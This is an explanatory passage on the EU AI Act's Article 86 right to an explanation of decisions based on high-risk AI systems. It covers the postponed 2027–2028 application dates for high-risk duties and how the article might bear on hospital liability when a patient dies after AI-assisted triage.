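Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A feature attribution would probably not be enough of an explanation. If a doctor made the final choice, her reasons are also among the main elements.

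The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 14 follows these dates. Article 86's starting date is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may in practice have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

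Neither article determines who must pay if a patient dies. That depends on other laws, and none of the experiments on blame shows how a court would rule. But Article 86 could influence such a case, because the hospital that must provide the explanation may also be the party the family wants to sue. The hospital could truthfully stress that a doctor made the final decision and leave out how little time she had to make it.
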